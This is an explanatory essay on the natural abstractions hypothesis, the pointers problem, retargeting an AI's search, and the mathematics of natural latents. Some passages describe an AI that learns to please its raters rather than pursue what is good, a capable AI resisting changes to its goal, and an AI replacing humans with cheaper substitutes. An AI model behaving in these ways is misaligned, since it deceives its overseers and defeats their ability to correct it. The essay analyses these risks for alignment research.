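# The natural abstractions hypothesis, and whether there are too many natural concepts to point an AI at the right one

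## What natural abstractions are and what it means to point an AI at one

The natural abstractions hypothesis is the claim that the world favours certain high-level summaries, such as "tree", "temperature" or "person", and that most minds that learn to predict it, whether human brains, artificial neural networks or another kind of mind, will end up using roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), has developed the hypothesis since about 2020.

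The natural abstractions hypothesis matters for alignment because, if an AI system already has the concept its designers care about, they can concentrate on directing the system at that concept instead of building it from scratch. Charlie Steiner, who writes on alignment, objected in December 2022 that there may be too many natural concepts for this to work, with several similar concepts for every one that people mean.

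### Abstractions, and the claim that minds share them

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. When a computer runs a program, for example, far more electrons move through its chips than anyone could track. An engineer can record only the voltages at various points and still predict what the machine will do almost as well as by tracking every electron. The engineer can then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a network of logic gates that turn ones and zeros into other ones and zeros. If X is the full low-level state of the system, an abstraction is a function F, and F(X) is the summary. Abstractions sometimes leak, meaning that a discarded detail affects the result. An overheating chip may flip a bit, and the logic-gate description will then give the wrong answer.

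Most possible functions F are useless. Recording the position of only every thousandth electron would also give a much smaller description of the computer, but it would help predict almost nothing. Wentworth argues that a good summary keeps the information that is relevant far away from the system. One of his examples in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) is a box of balls that bounce around without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about where the balls started grows until an observer can no longer predict their positions, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed. Only those three quantities remain useful to the observer, and physicists use the same three to describe an ideal gas. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation.

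This is also the reason to expect different minds to use the same concepts. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair is moving, because noise wipes out those details before they can affect the mouse. A dog chasing the cat and a robot trying not to run it over need the same information, even though all three have different goals.

A natural abstraction, then, is an abstraction that a wide range of minds would learn and use because of how the world is structured. Wentworth split the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

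- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold the information relevant far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.

He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. A researcher could simulate a realistic system in detail, compute what information survives at a distance, and check whether the result is small and whether a person would recognise it. He regards convergence as a more mathematical question, to be answered with theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, though in 2021 he was not yet sure what those theorems should be.

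In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth supported the hypothesis by pointing out that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. If a picture takes n bits to store, there are 2^n possible pictures. A rule for "apple" has to answer yes or no to each of them, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. A learner that didn't favour any of these rules in advance would need something like 2^n labelled pictures to settle on one, and for an ordinary digital image n is in the millions. Babies must therefore begin with a short list of candidate concepts, and natural abstractions would explain what is on the list. This is good evidence that such a list exists, but weaker evidence that an AI would have the same one, since babies and their parents share a brain design as well as an environment. It also doesn't show how many of the candidates are similar to "apple".

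### Four finer claims

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner later broke the idea that minds share abstractions into four separate claims, which they numbered 1a to 1d:

- 1a: Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same, relatively small pool of abstractions, and ignore the vast majority of the information in the world.
- 1b: The pool is roughly discrete, so that its members stand apart and do not blend into one another.
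- 1c: Most general-purpose minds can learn any abstraction in the pool, much as a person who has never seen snow picks up the concept soon after meeting some.
- 1d: Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems that use these abstractions.

The dispute over pointing depends on claim 1b, discreteness. The gear in the earlier example has a speed of rotation ω and a temperature T. One mind might track the two separately, while another might track only the combined quantity ω^α · T^β, for some numbers α and β. Varying α and β smoothly gives an endless family of summaries, each keeping slightly different information about the gear. Claim 1b is that real minds use ω and T rather than mixtures of them. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow for some variation, because minds with different values and surroundings may do best with slightly different summaries, but it has to be small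 enough that neighbouring abstractions remain distinct. If they do, a rough indication will pick one of them out. 1b could fail even if the other three claims held, and an AI would then have the concept people mean along with many others very similar to it.

None of the four claims defines which minds count as "most", and Wentworth conceded on AXRP that his mathematics did not yet address the question. Without a definition, the hypothesis is hard to refute. If two systems have different concepts, a defender can always say that the hypothesis doesn't cover one of them.

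A weaker position accepts that minds agree on concepts but doubts that the structure of the world is the main reason. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) uses an analogy from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but came to look alike because they all had to move fast through water. Octopuses and squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because they have no backbone. Minds might likewise share a concept because they learned from similar data under similar pressures, and might stop sharing it if the architecture or training changed. One reader replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal, which would make the two positions less different. Any remaining difference matters directly for alignment, because a concept that humans and AI systems share only under present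 conditions may not stay shared when those conditions change.

### The pointers problem

Shared concepts matter to alignment because of a puzzle about how an AI could learn a person's goals. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Most pictures of those worlds show no trace of it, so the person ranks them as highly as the peaceful ones. A few include a news broadcast showing mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may well conclude that the person objects to genocides only when they reach the news.

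The person cares about what happens to the victims, and the pictures were only evidence about that. Most human goals are like this. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet. Nobody observes a friend's happiness, or even a tree, directly. Light reaches the eye, and the mind infers the tree using a world model, which is whatever a mind or network uses internally to predict its surroundings. The tree is a latent variable in that model, meaning a quantity that can't be observed directly but explains what the observer sees. Wentworth models a human as an idealised agent that picks the action with the highest expected value of a function u, which scores how well things have gone. He argues that the inputs to u are mostly latent variables in the agent's own world model.

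An AI's world model has its own set of concepts, or ontology. To serve a person's goals, the AI must work out which things in that ontology, if any, correspond to the person's "friend" and "tree". This is the pointers problem. A follow-up essay on *The Pointers Problem* uses the name for a cluster of related difficulties, but the one that matters here is translation between ontologies. Sometimes no translation exists. A person may value the happiness of ghosts, for example, but nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to "ghost". More often, the person's goal may have no definition in the AI's own model, but adopting the person's model would mean taking on their mistakes and predicting badly. A premodern thinker's model, for instance, may have had no room for genetic engineering.

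The natural abstractions hypothesis suggests that at least some concepts can be translated between very different minds, because both minds have found the same pattern. For example, trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different world model could notice this.

### Why a perfect simulation is not enough

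An AI can predict people accurately without having a concept of their values that a programmer could point to. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines a program that predicts what a group of people will say and do as well as possible by simulating every molecule in them. In one sense the program contains everything there is to know about their values, because the values are present in the simulated people exactly as they are in the real ones. But the program represents the people only as a very long list of molecules, and no entry on the list stands for what they care about. To use their values as a target, a programmer would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules amount to a value and how to read that value from the simulation.

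The same goes for trees in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest. If the simulation predicts the forest well, the trees must be in there somewhere, but we still don't know how to find them. To find them, we need what Wentworth calls the embedding, the rule that connects the high-level thing to the low-level description. He uses "pointing to human values" to mean, roughly, specifying that rule for human values.

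In some real neural networks, unlike in the simulation, researchers have found a single neuron, or a particular direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that a simulation of every molecule doesn't need summaries because it keeps all the details at every step, while a network with limited capacity has to compress. If the hypothesis is right, the network will tend to compress into natural abstractions, and some of those will be concepts that people have words for.

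### Three ways of pointing

Pointing an AI at a concept in its world model means making the AI aim at that concept. The intended concept is the one that the people pointing the AI have in mind. A rival concept is another concept in the AI's world model that fits the same examples or description. Suppose a forestry agency wants an AI system to look after trees.

The agency could train the system on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tree" or "not tree". This amounts to an extensional definition, which lists what falls under a concept and what does not. Nobody has to know how the system represents trees internally. But the examples must distinguish the intended concept from the alternatives, and where they don't, the system must happen to learn the intended one. If every tree in the photographs is alive, the labels fit "tree" and "living tree" equally well. They also fit "whatever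 the agency's staff would label a tree". Every scheme of this kind has an alternative like that, because someone or something always has to produce the labels.

Another way, called retargeting, is to find the system's internal representation of "tree" and the part of the network that represents its goal, then replace the goal with the tree representation. This requires that the concept have a reasonably compact representation, that the goal have an identifiable location, and that researchers be able to recognise both. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth was not confident that they could recognise a representation of human values, since nobody yet knew what sort of mathematical object to look for. *Convergence of abstractions*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, describes a variant that doesn't require finding an existing goal. Researchers would take a system whose world model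 represents human values accurately enough and build a relatively simple optimiser around it that points to that representation. Dovetail presents this as one possible stage in a longer programme, and far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence. Both versions can fail without anyone noticing, because a representation that responds to trees in every test may actually stand for foliage.

The agency could also tell the system, in words, to protect the trees. Where this works, it is much the easiest of the three methods, and shared concepts make it work better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, gives the example of asking an AI for a copy of a strawberry that is identical cell by cell but not molecule by molecule. One sentence may be enough if the AI has our concept of a cell; otherwise the speaker has to explain much more. An instruction also needs a system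 that already aims to do what the speaker means. Designers have to instil that aim beforehand, by training or editing, and they could end up instilling a similar one instead, such as doing what the speaker will approve of afterwards.

### Having a concept and aiming at it

Two chess players share the concepts of king, check and checkmate, and will agree on whether a given position is checkmate. But one is trying to bring checkmate about while the other is trying to prevent it. Understanding exactly what the other wants makes each a more dangerous opponent.

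An AI may likewise understand what people want without pursuing it, since predicting human behaviour well requires some concept of what humans want. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell say that the system has to wire its own goals into the concept, and that keeping track of "quoted human concepts" is not enough. A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* made a similar point about morality, noting that people understand both selfishness and altruism although they are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic. Evidence that AI systems form human concepts is therefore evidence that there is something to point them at, but it doesn't show that anyone has succeeded in doing so.

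Pointing an AI at a concept can fail in two ways because of the concept itself. The AI may lack the concept because it divides the world differently, which leaves labels, edits and instructions with nothing to attach to. Or it may have the concept along with so many similar ones that the labels, edits or instructions fit several of them about equally well. Wentworth's hope that alignment might come about without special effort depends first on the AI having the concept. Steiner raises the second problem, objecting that a phrase such as "human values" may match many similar concepts, all of them natural, and that people might be content with only a few of those as the aim of a powerful AI. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* tentatively replies that naturalness comes in degrees, and that the most natural concepts are those that the largest share of efficient learning algorithms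 favour.

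## The case that shared concepts make alignment easier

Wentworth's most optimistic argument is that developers might align an AI without solving the alignment problem. In *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), he gave this about a 10% chance if they just kept improving neural networks with more data and computing power. He has since placed more hope in editing a network's goal directly.

### How ordinary training might be enough

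The argument has two steps, which match two stages of training. In the first, unsupervised learning, a network learns to predict large amounts of unlabelled data, such as text or video. Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple embedding of human values, meaning a short rule for finding those values inside the network.

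Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction, even though evolution left people with a jumble of drives and rules of thumb. He argues that a tree is a jumble of biological machinery too, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thinks a summary of a human would include values in roughly the way that a summary of a tree would include its branching pattern. Such a summary is useful for prediction. If a woman is afraid of losing her job, for example, that fear helps predict what she says to her manager, what she puts off buying and how well she sleeps. A network with limited capacity does better to represent the fear once than to learn a separate rule for each effect.

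In the second stage, developers train the network further on a smaller set of examples or ratings that indicate what they want. These data always contain mistakes. But a network that already represents human values only has to connect that concept to its behaviour, which takes much less learning than building the concept from the ratings. Training may therefore settle on human values as the easiest good fit, even though they don't match every rating. Wentworth put the chance of this at 10 to 20%, given that the first step had succeeded. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 7 to 14%, or about 10% overall.

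The second step depends on how much data there is and what errors it contains. Suppose raters judge an AI's proposed actions as good or bad, and 2% of their judgments are wrong because they overlook a certain kind of hidden harm. Among 1,000 ratings, there will be 20 mistakes, which the network can treat as noise, and human values will still be the simplest explanation of the rest. Among 10 million ratings, there will be 200,000 mistakes with the same pattern, and a network that learns how the raters work can predict them all. "What the raters would approve of" then fits the data better than "what is good". With only a few dozen ratings, "polite" or "legal" might fit as well as either.

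So the data must be good enough to suggest the intended concept but too poor to reveal how the developers collected them. Nobody knows how wide this range is, or whether it exists for a given system. It probably narrows as AI improves, because a more capable network needs fewer ratings to learn how the raters behave. Collecting more feedback of the same kind could make the outcome worse.

Wentworth no longer relies on this step, though he had never thought it likely to work. In a comment on his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he wrote that he doesn't expect current training methods to point an AI robustly in any direction its builders intend. He still expects AI systems to have concepts that people could use.

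### What depends on sharing concepts

In the same essay, Wentworth considers what would happen if natural abstraction failed so badly that nobody could translate human concepts faithfully into an AI's ontology. An AI could not then follow instructions reliably, because it would have no way to represent what the words mean. If its goal were to keep humans alive, the goal would refer to its own version of "human", and it might replace people with something that met that definition but needed fewer resources. Researchers who studied its internals would find only rough correlations with human ideas, which could break down in new situations. Wentworth says he would find Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism reasonable in such a world. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI concepts at about 10 to 20%.

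Even if a translation between human concepts and an AI's exists, a very long one would cause trouble, because people would have to get many details right to point the AI at the right concept. If the natural abstractions hypothesis is true, the translation should be short, leaving fewer chances for mistakes. That would help most alignment proposals, including ones that never mention the hypothesis.

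Yudkowsky's answer to the essay was more moderate than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from human ones when they involve what the AI can do, and most when they depend on its own inner workings. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand, and an AI that doesn't experience effort might categorize things differently. He puts human values in this group, along with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

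He also guessed that the bigger disagreement was about whether machine learning can point an AI anywhere in particular, even when a suitable concept exists. Wentworth replied that he also doubted machine learning could do this. So both think ordinary training is an unreliable way to point an AI. They differ more on whether the AI will contain the right concepts for some better method to use.

### Replacing the goal of a search

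Wentworth argued for one such method, retargeting, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Many alignment schemes would work better with good tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Wentworth argued that with very good tools, researchers could skip most of these schemes and set the AI's goal themselves, an approach he called "Just Retarget the Search".

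The network must have an internal concept of something suitable to aim at, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends. It must also contain a general-purpose search process, which can take in any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it. A satellite navigation system does this for routes, using the same program to find the way to any destination the driver enters.

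The operator would then insert the representation of the target where the search receives its goal. In the forestry agency's case, researchers might discover that the system was searching for plans that staff would rate highly. They would replace "high ratings" with "healthy trees" as the goal, and leave the system's knowledge of forests and its planning ability unchanged.

This approach is attractive because the operator doesn't have to rely on training to produce the intended goal. That removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. But someone still has to choose a target that would be good for a powerful AI to pursue, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth also expected that the operator would usually have to describe the target in the AI's internal language, rather than find it as a single ready-made item. He guessed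 that "user intention" would be easier to describe than "human values".

He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. The system also can't be too weak, because it has to preserve the target's meaning when its ontology changes. For instance, if it learned that one of its basic categories was really two different things, a goal stated in terms of that category might no longer make sense.

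### Would a network contain such a search?

Wentworth expects networks to learn a general-purpose search because hard problems break into smaller ones. A program planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can find a route to Sacramento, then use the same procedure to find a route from there to Seattle. A network that faces many kinds of problem can save space by learning one such procedure instead of a separate one for every task, and training tends to favour compact solutions. The procedure has to accept new goals to be useful, so an operator should be able to give it one too.

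Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted this in the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* because he regarded it as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. A network also has limited compute for search. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but not 10^100, so most of the work must be in coming up with good plans to compare. If years of training have tuned the way the system comes up with plans to the old goal, changing the goal may leave it considering the wrong ones.

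Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb don't depend on the goal. Someone solving a maze can begin by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight-line distance to the exit. That distance is a useful guide to which paths to try first, and it works for any start and exit. Dropping some of a problem's constraints is a general way to produce such guides. These guides depend mostly on the environment, which stays the same when the goal changes.

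One commenter illustrated the limits of this reply with Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on specialised knowledge of which positions are likely to win. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, most of that knowledge would become useless, including its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth accepted that specialised systems have an advantage on their own tasks, but said that the most dangerous AI systems will be general ones. Another participant thought that a retargeted system might pursue human values less efficiently than its old goal but still do well enough, provided it didn't have to compete with many systems that hadn't been retargeted.

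Shah eventually agreed that a network could be built as Wentworth described, though he still expected real ones to rely more on specialised skills. *Searching for Search* (2022) raises the more basic difficulty that researchers don't have a clear idea of what "search" would look like inside a trained network. Some models give better answers when they think for longer, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a model can reason through many possibilities without having a separately stored goal that an operator could replace.

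### The objection that there may be no place for a goal

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a deeper objection. He expects the first powerful AI systems to be a tangle of mechanisms that push in different directions, with no single overriding goal. Such a system's eventual behavior would depend on how it resolved these conflicts as it reflected on them. It might settle on one goal in time, but Soares argues that by then it would be too capable to let anyone change it. If he is right, researchers could find a perfect representation of human values and still be unable to make it the system's goal.

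Wentworth's account already allows for many temporary goals. A system may run its search thousands of times a day to solve small problems, but the operator needs to replace only the goal of what he calls the "outermost call", which all the other calls serve. When Shah asked whether researchers with complete access to an adult human's brain could retarget that person in this way, Wentworth answered that they basically could. A colleague of his had been asked at various times to build a prototype of an office, deal with neighbours' complaints at a party and ship books abroad by Christmas. He worked out how to do each, so people must have some general ability to plan for whatever goal they are given. Wentworth added that a person whose search always served one fixed goal would be very unlike a normal human.

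The example of the colleague is much better evidence for temporary retargeting than for setting an outermost goal. He accepted each task for his own reasons, and could have refused or lost interest. Soares's objection is about those reasons.

The best reply to it appeared in a discussion of *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research programme. One participant observed that he could imagine having completely different goals and make plans for them that were not much worse than the plans he made for his real goals. His planning ability was therefore largely independent of his values, at least over short periods. If an edit could start that kind of reasoning and keep it going, it would direct a good deal of planning power at a chosen target, however tangled the person's real values were.

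His opponent accepted that very advanced neuroscience might make someone work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but thought it would be much harder to make the change last. Suppose a neuroscientist edited a man who will spend 50 years alone on an island with plenty of food, so that he devotes much of that time to one problem in number theory. Eventually he will ask why he is working on it. Removing his ability to ask such questions would probably damage his mathematics too, because a mathematician has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. Giving him a false memory of a promised reward might help, but anyone who could make the memory convincing could probably offer him a real reward.

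After several hours on the problem, the same critic became somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research tasks, as long as the editor could accept a large loss of effort. Repeated edits also looked more promising than a single one. Wentworth had similarly suggested in 2022 that researchers retarget the search regularly during training, starting while it was only partly formed. This might get around Soares's point about timing, since researchers would act before the system could resist, but their tools would have to work on a half-formed search and keep working as it develops. The reply makes short-term redirection plausible, but giving the system a lasting goal remains much more doubtful.

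### The things people value, and human values themselves

Wentworth later said that *Alignment By Default* had failed to explain an important distinction. He claims that the things people value are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether "human values" is one. In a later comment, he said that his original 70% had been for the claim about the things people value together with the natural abstractions hypothesis itself, and that he would now give at least 85%.

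The function u from *The Pointers Problem*, which scores how well things have gone, makes the difference clear. Its inputs, such as a friend's happiness or a person's freedom, can be written x1, x2 and so on:

u(x1, x2, ..., xk)

Wentworth is confident only about the x's, and an AI may represent all of them accurately without representing u, the rule that weighs them against each other. Two people can mean the same thing by "freedom" and "safety" but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Wentworth regards such differences, especially between distant cultures, as the main reason to doubt that human values form a natural abstraction. He intuitively thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, although he isn't very confident of this either. He agrees with Soares that even these might be natural only in a world made up mainly of human minds.

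An AI could nevertheless form a concept of human values by studying people. One reader compared this to how aliens might learn about shapes. Any civilisation is likely to discover the sphere, but aliens would never think of the exact shape of a human body until they met humans, and then they would soon have a concept for it. Similarly, "human values" may be too peculiar for most minds to arrive at independently, but an AI that deals with people every day still needs some representation of what they mean by the phrase. The reader thought there might be more than one valid way to work out what people value, but hoped for one clear answer or at least a short list.

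The narrower claim seriously weakens the argument for alignment by default, which assumes that the AI already has a representation of human values and that training will make it the AI's goal. If the AI has only the ingredients of that representation, the flawed ratings must also teach it how to combine them, which a ready-made concept would have made unnecessary. An AI that learned about human values by studying people would still have the concept, but as part of its knowledge about humans, with no special tendency to become its own goal.

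Retargeting has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the AI coming to share human values naturally, so the operator can use a concept that the AI formed only to understand humans. If no single concept is available, the operator can try to define one by combining concepts that humans and the AI share, or choose a simpler target such as user intention. But the operator must then know what to specify, and a list of the shared concepts doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

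A critic of *The Plan* argued that even some ingredients of human values, such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness, may be natural concepts for creatures with human brains but much less natural for an AI. Human values also change as people learn and reflect, in ways that may depend on how their brains work. The critic concluded that an AI with a different kind of mind would need an indirect target, such as what people would want after much more thought. The critic doubted that this would be a simple concept for an AI to learn or for anyone to point at. These doubts make the estimate of "at least 85%" look high for the more personal things people value, though it may be reasonable for trees or physical safety.

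### Where the research stood at the end of 2025

Wentworth and Lorell still aim to retarget an AI's search. According to *The Plan* (31 December 2025), they first want to understand agency and abstraction well enough to build interpretability tools that keep working in new situations. Researchers would then look through an AI's concepts for a good target and point the AI's search at it. Wentworth describes this as typical of a range of possible plans. He and Lorell work mainly on abstraction because they think most plans that could otherwise succeed will get stuck without that work.

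Their main result so far is the theory of natural latents, which gives conditions for two minds to share a concept. Wentworth calls it a major foothold, but in 2025 they shifted their focus to looking for the next one. They are studying what makes a particular summary suit a physical system, and also how patterns in the world come to be represented in trained networks. They hope the work on networks will let researchers read natural abstractions out of a network without knowing beforehand what those abstractions are.

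Wentworth says that the work on physical systems is much further along than the work on networks, where none of the available tools yet answers the central question. Even for physical systems, natural latents help identify what information a high-level description should contain, but are much less help in determining its form. Wentworth wants to know why engineers so often describe systems as boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram, and whether every natural abstraction can take that form. The theory may also show which quantities belong in a law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, without showing how they are related.

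Some readers thought more work remained than this suggests. One complained that the theory groups together very different things, such as a particular rigid object and a general category like "tree", and recommended studying individual concepts in detail before looking for a general law. Even by Wentworth's own account, the programme hasn't yet produced a method for finding a concept in a network, which is the first thing retargeting requires.

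### The premises of pointing

Pointing an AI at a concept in its world model will work only if all of the following hold:

- **The AI has the concept.** It must represent the intended concept, or be able to express it fairly briefly using concepts it does represent. Wentworth's 70% and 85% are estimates about this premise.
- **The concept is distinct.** The examples, edit or instruction must fit the intended concept better than its rivals.
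- **The method selects it.** Training must settle on the intended concept despite flaws in the data, or researchers must be able to recognise its representation inside the network.
- **The AI can take it as a goal.** For retargeting, this means a search with a goal that researchers can replace. Training needs no such tidy arrangement, but it must still make the concept govern what the AI does.
- **The connection lasts.** The AI must go on pursuing the same thing as it learns more, revises its ontology and reflects on its own aims.
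- **The target is a good one.** People must be content with what a powerful AI would do in pursuit of the concept they chose, including in situations they never considered.

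## The mathematics of when two minds must share a concept

Two agents may predict the world equally well while using different concepts to explain it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when knowing one agent's concepts is enough to work out a particular concept of the other's. The theorem bears more directly on whether an AI will have the intended concept than on whether that concept will be distinct from its rivals. It grew out of the earlier question of what information about a system remains useful far away from it.

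### Information at a distance

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) approaches that earlier question by comparing the physical world to the children's game of Telephone, in which players pass a whispered message along a line. A thermometer across the kitchen can respond to a hot toaster only through the air between them, and each layer of air can pass on only what reached it from the layer before.

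Let M0 be the original message and Mn the version that the nth player hears. The mutual information between them, I(M0; Mn), is the average number of bits by which hearing Mn reduces uncertainty about M0. Players can lose information about the original message but can't create any, because all they know about it is what they heard. So I(M0; Mn) never rises along the line, and since it can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit. Late in the line it barely changes from one player to the next, so players there pass on the remaining information almost perfectly.

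Suppose the message is "dish" or "fish" with equal probability, and each player mishears one word as the other 10% of the time. The first player's version carries about 0.53 of the possible 1 bit of information about the original. By the tenth player, less than 0.01 bits remain. But if the game also includes longer words and nobody mistakes a short word for a long one, the last player can still tell whether the original word was short or long.

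Wentworth proved that only a deterministic constraint can carry information without loss. This is an equation between neighbouring messages that always holds, such as "both words have the same length". Its general form is

f(Mn) = g(Mn+1)

where f and g pick out the part of each message that stays the same. For Wentworth's box of bouncing balls, the messages are the detailed states of the balls at successive moments, and the constraints are that their number and total energy stay the same.

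In the proof, f(Mn) is the set of probabilities that someone who heard Mn should give to the possible original messages. If the next message carries as much information about the original, it must lead to the same probabilities. One reader thought this was close to a tautology, because you need to remember only what a message implies about the original, and you can't keep losing information for ever. That seems fair. The proof shows that some conserved quantity exists whenever information survives, but it gives no method for finding a simple one, like temperature, in a system that nobody has analysed.

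Information can also survive when every copy of it is noisy. Wentworth imagines someone who cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 cm per cut. However many stages there are, the average length of the latest strings still gives the original length to within about 1 cm, because the number of strings doubles each time and many of the errors cancel out. If the person made only one copy at each stage, the errors would build up without limit.

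Wentworth later built his account of abstraction around this kind of repetition. Information about a system is redundant if many parts of the system each carry it. For example, any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning, but not the exact velocity of a distant atom.

Wentworth's original test for redundancy was to redraw the parts of a system one at a time. For example, if five people have each written down the same phone number, someone could repeatedly pick a note at random, erase it, and rewrite it by consulting the other four. After thousands of rounds, the phone number would remain but the original handwriting would be gone. He defined the amount of redundant information as the mutual information between the starting state and the state after endless redrawing. This definition needs only a list of parts, whereas the telephone theorem needs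 a chain of layers between a sender and a receiver.

### Natural latents

A natural latent must be redundant and account for everything the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who both model a pair of observable things, X1 and X2, such as the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2, but they may explain those probabilities with different latent variables and disagree about anything else.

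Write A for Alice's latent and B for Bob's. A latent Λ is natural over X1 and X2 if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ). For someone who already knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further help in predicting the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

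The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Measuring either region gives the temperature, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one region's molecules by studying the other's. "Above or below freezing" meets only the redundancy condition. Measuring either region is enough to determine it, but the regions also share an exact temperature, so someone who knows only whether the gas is above or below freezing could still measure one region to help predict the other.

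Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, because a good model should explain why its observations go together. They then prove that Alice can be sure her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if A is natural.

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose that A takes separate values, like the numbers on a die, and that Alice can read it off either part, so A = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Bob gives the same probabilities to the observations as she does, so this equation holds in his model too. Now suppose that Bob's latent has the value b. Given b, X1 and X2 are independent, and therefore f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent as well. But both of them equal A, so for any value a,

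P(A = a | b) = P(f1(X1) = a | b) · P(f2(X2) = a | b) = P(A = a | b)²

The only numbers that equal their own squares are 0 and 1, so one value of A is certain given b and all the others are impossible. This means that A is a function of B.

To see why Alice's latent A has to be redundant, suppose Bob uses X1 as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X1 learns nothing about X2 from seeing X1 again. For A to still be a function of Bob's latent, X1 alone must determine A. Bob could equally have used X2, so X2 alone must also determine A.

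The proof that A is a function of B doesn't use the assumption that A satisfies mediation. That assumption rules out trivial latents, such as one that always has the value 7, which is redundant and is a function of anything Bob might use but contains no information. Mediation ensures that Alice's latent contains all the information the two parts share. If Bob's latent is natural too, the same proof works in both directions, so each latent is a function of the other. They can then differ only in how they label the same information, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

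A natural latent is therefore both the smallest latent that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell think this gives many kinds of mind a reason to use it. A system that can pass only a little information from one part of its model to another should favour the smallest sufficient summary. A system that must keep working when any one input fails should track information that its other inputs can also supply. They offer this as intuition and don't prove that real learning systems behave this way, so Wentworth's convergence claim still needs other support.

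### How much error the theorem allows

Few real systems meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let ε_med be the mutual information between X1 and X2 that remains given Bob's latent. Let ε_red be an upper limit on how uncertain someone would be about Alice's latent after seeing either part alone. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty, and for two parts the theorem gives

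H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Small errors in the conditions therefore lead to only a small error in the translation. The bound gets worse as the number of parts increases beyond two, so it often helps to group many small observations into two large ones.

The theorem doesn't make a similar allowance for disagreement about the observations themselves. An AI more capable than humans would predict many things better than people do, so its distribution over X1 and X2 would differ from theirs for those things. The guarantee applies directly only where people and the AI make the same predictions.

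### A coin and two batches of flips

Suppose Alice flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She doesn't know the coin's bias, which is its chance of landing heads, and before the first flip she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let X1 and X2 be the two batches of flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

The coin's bias satisfies redundancy only approximately, because each batch of 1,000 flips gives an estimate of it rather than its exact value. For a coin that is close to fair, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016. A fair coin will typically produce between 484 and 516 heads, so two people who each saw one batch would form nearly the same estimate.

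The errors depend on how precisely Alice records the bias. Neither batch can determine it to six decimal places. Rounding it to the nearest tenth makes the latent more redundant, because the batches will usually give the same figure, but it also makes the latent a worse mediator, because the figure no longer explains everything the batches have in common. For example, a coin with a bias of 0.64 will tend to produce about 640 heads in each batch, and knowing only that the bias rounds to 0.6 doesn't account for this match.

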